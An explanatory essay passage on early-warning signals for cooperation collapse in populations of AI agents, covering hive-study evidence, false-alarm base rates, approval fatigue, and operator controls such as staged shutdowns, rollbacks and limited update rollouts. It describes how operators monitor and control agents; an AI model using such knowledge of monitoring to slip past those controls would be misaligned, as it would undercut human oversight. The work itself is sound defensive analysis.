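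Studies of warning signs should include systems that survived as well as those that collapsed. Proverbio and colleagues studied ten honeybee hives in northern Italy, five of which were infested with mites and collapsed. They scored each indicator by the chance that it ranks a collapsing hive above a surviving one, so guessing scores 0.5. With daily temperatures, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. With readings every 20 minutes, they scored 0.53 and 0.38. Both indicators often rose before a collapse, but they also rose in hives that survived. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, scoring 0.57 with daily temperatures and 0.66 with the 20-minute readings.

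Ten hives are too few for precise scores, and hive temperature is an imperfect measure of a colony's strength. The result is still a useful warning for studies of agents, because Proverbio and colleagues found that their models of bee colonies do slow down before collapse. In simulations of one model, the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data, and one-year records showed no lasting signal.

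The newer methods need the same kind of test. Every parameter range that Bandara and colleagues simulated contains a transition, so their success rates don't show how often the adjusted variance would rise without one. Zhang and colleagues measured autocorrelation in their language-model communities only in runs that didn't collapse, so their results don't show how it behaves before a collapse. These gaps are easy to fix for simulated agents. An experimenter can run hundreds of populations with the control parameter moving towards a threshold and hundreds more with it fixed or moving away, then count the alarms in both groups.

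### How many alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate indicator gives mostly false alarms if collapses are rare. In an invented example, a company monitors 1,000 populations of agents for a month, and 10 of them are going to collapse. An indicator that detects 80 percent of collapses and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other populations would give 8 correct warnings and 99 false alarms.

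| | Will collapse | Won't collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No alarm | 2 | 891 | 893 |

About 93 percent of the alarms are false. If half the populations were going to collapse, as in many experiments, the same indicator would give 400 true alarms and 50 false ones.

Even a much better indicator might give more false alarms than true ones. Masuda got no false alarms in 100 runs of each model, but the actual false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3 percent. At that rate, the company would get about 30 false alarms a month and at most 10 true ones. Checking more often produces more false alarms. If an indicator has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each week and the weeks are independent, a healthy population has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

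Frequent false alarms also change how people respond. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe a related problem called approval fatigue, in which people who see many confirmation requests from AI agents start approving them without scrutiny. They recommend that operators be able to respond in stages, first slowing agents down, then pausing them, then isolating them, and finally shutting them down. An alarm that is right 7 percent of the time could justify a closer look or a brief slowdown, but probably not a shutdown.

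### Pausing, rolling back and spacing out updates

For safety-critical systems, researchers have proposed forced pauses, a return to earlier strategies, and limits on how many agents update at once. These measures require very different amounts of warning.

A pause has to take effect before the population crosses the unstable state. Suppose the bonus in the stag hunt suddenly drops from 0 to 0.01 below the fold. Cooperation then takes about 20 time units to fall from 94 to 81 percent. If the operator pauses the agents and restores the bonus within that time, cooperation recovers. If the bonus instead drops to −0.2, the operator has less than 2 time units. When agents make many decisions per second, people may be too slow to react, so the pause would have to be automatic. In the flash crash of May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading was temporarily halted.

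A pause alone only delays defection. Agents will continue towards it when they resume, unless conditions improve during the pause, for example because a shared resource grows back.

Rolling back to an earlier state can work after a collapse, so it doesn't depend on an early warning. But the operator has to restore the agents' strategies as well as the conditions, because a population that has learned to defect may keep defecting under the old conditions. For Q-learners, that means saving their value estimates and restoring a copy that is old enough. In the runs that Goll and colleagues studied, the estimates drifted for a long time while cooperation looked stable, so if agents were restored from a copy made shortly before the collapse, their cooperation would soon collapse again. Even an older copy would only delay the collapse if nothing else changed.

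Some consequences outside the agents can't be undone. Bengio and colleagues assign responsibility for reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment in which it runs. They also describe proposals for immediate rollback after a coordination failure, and for grouping an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them together. A rollback could cancel a pending order or restore a deleted file, but it couldn't replace a resource that had been used up, so a warning still has to come before any irreversible action.

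Limiting how many agents update at once requires no alarm, and it gives the indicators a chance to detect a coming shift. Suppose an update has the same effect as lowering the bonus from 0 to −0.05. Updating every agent at once would take the stag hunt past its fold without warning. Updating a tenth of the agents at a time would lower the average bonus by about 0.005 per stage, and the population would pass the fold at the ninth stage.

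By the seventh stage, autocorrelation would have risen from 0.66 to 0.83. An operator would need about 130 observations at each stage, or about 1,000 time units in total, to detect that rise reliably. With 10,000 agents, the operator could then stop the rollout before cooperation collapsed, but with 1,000, random fluctuations would probably end cooperation before the operator had collected enough data.
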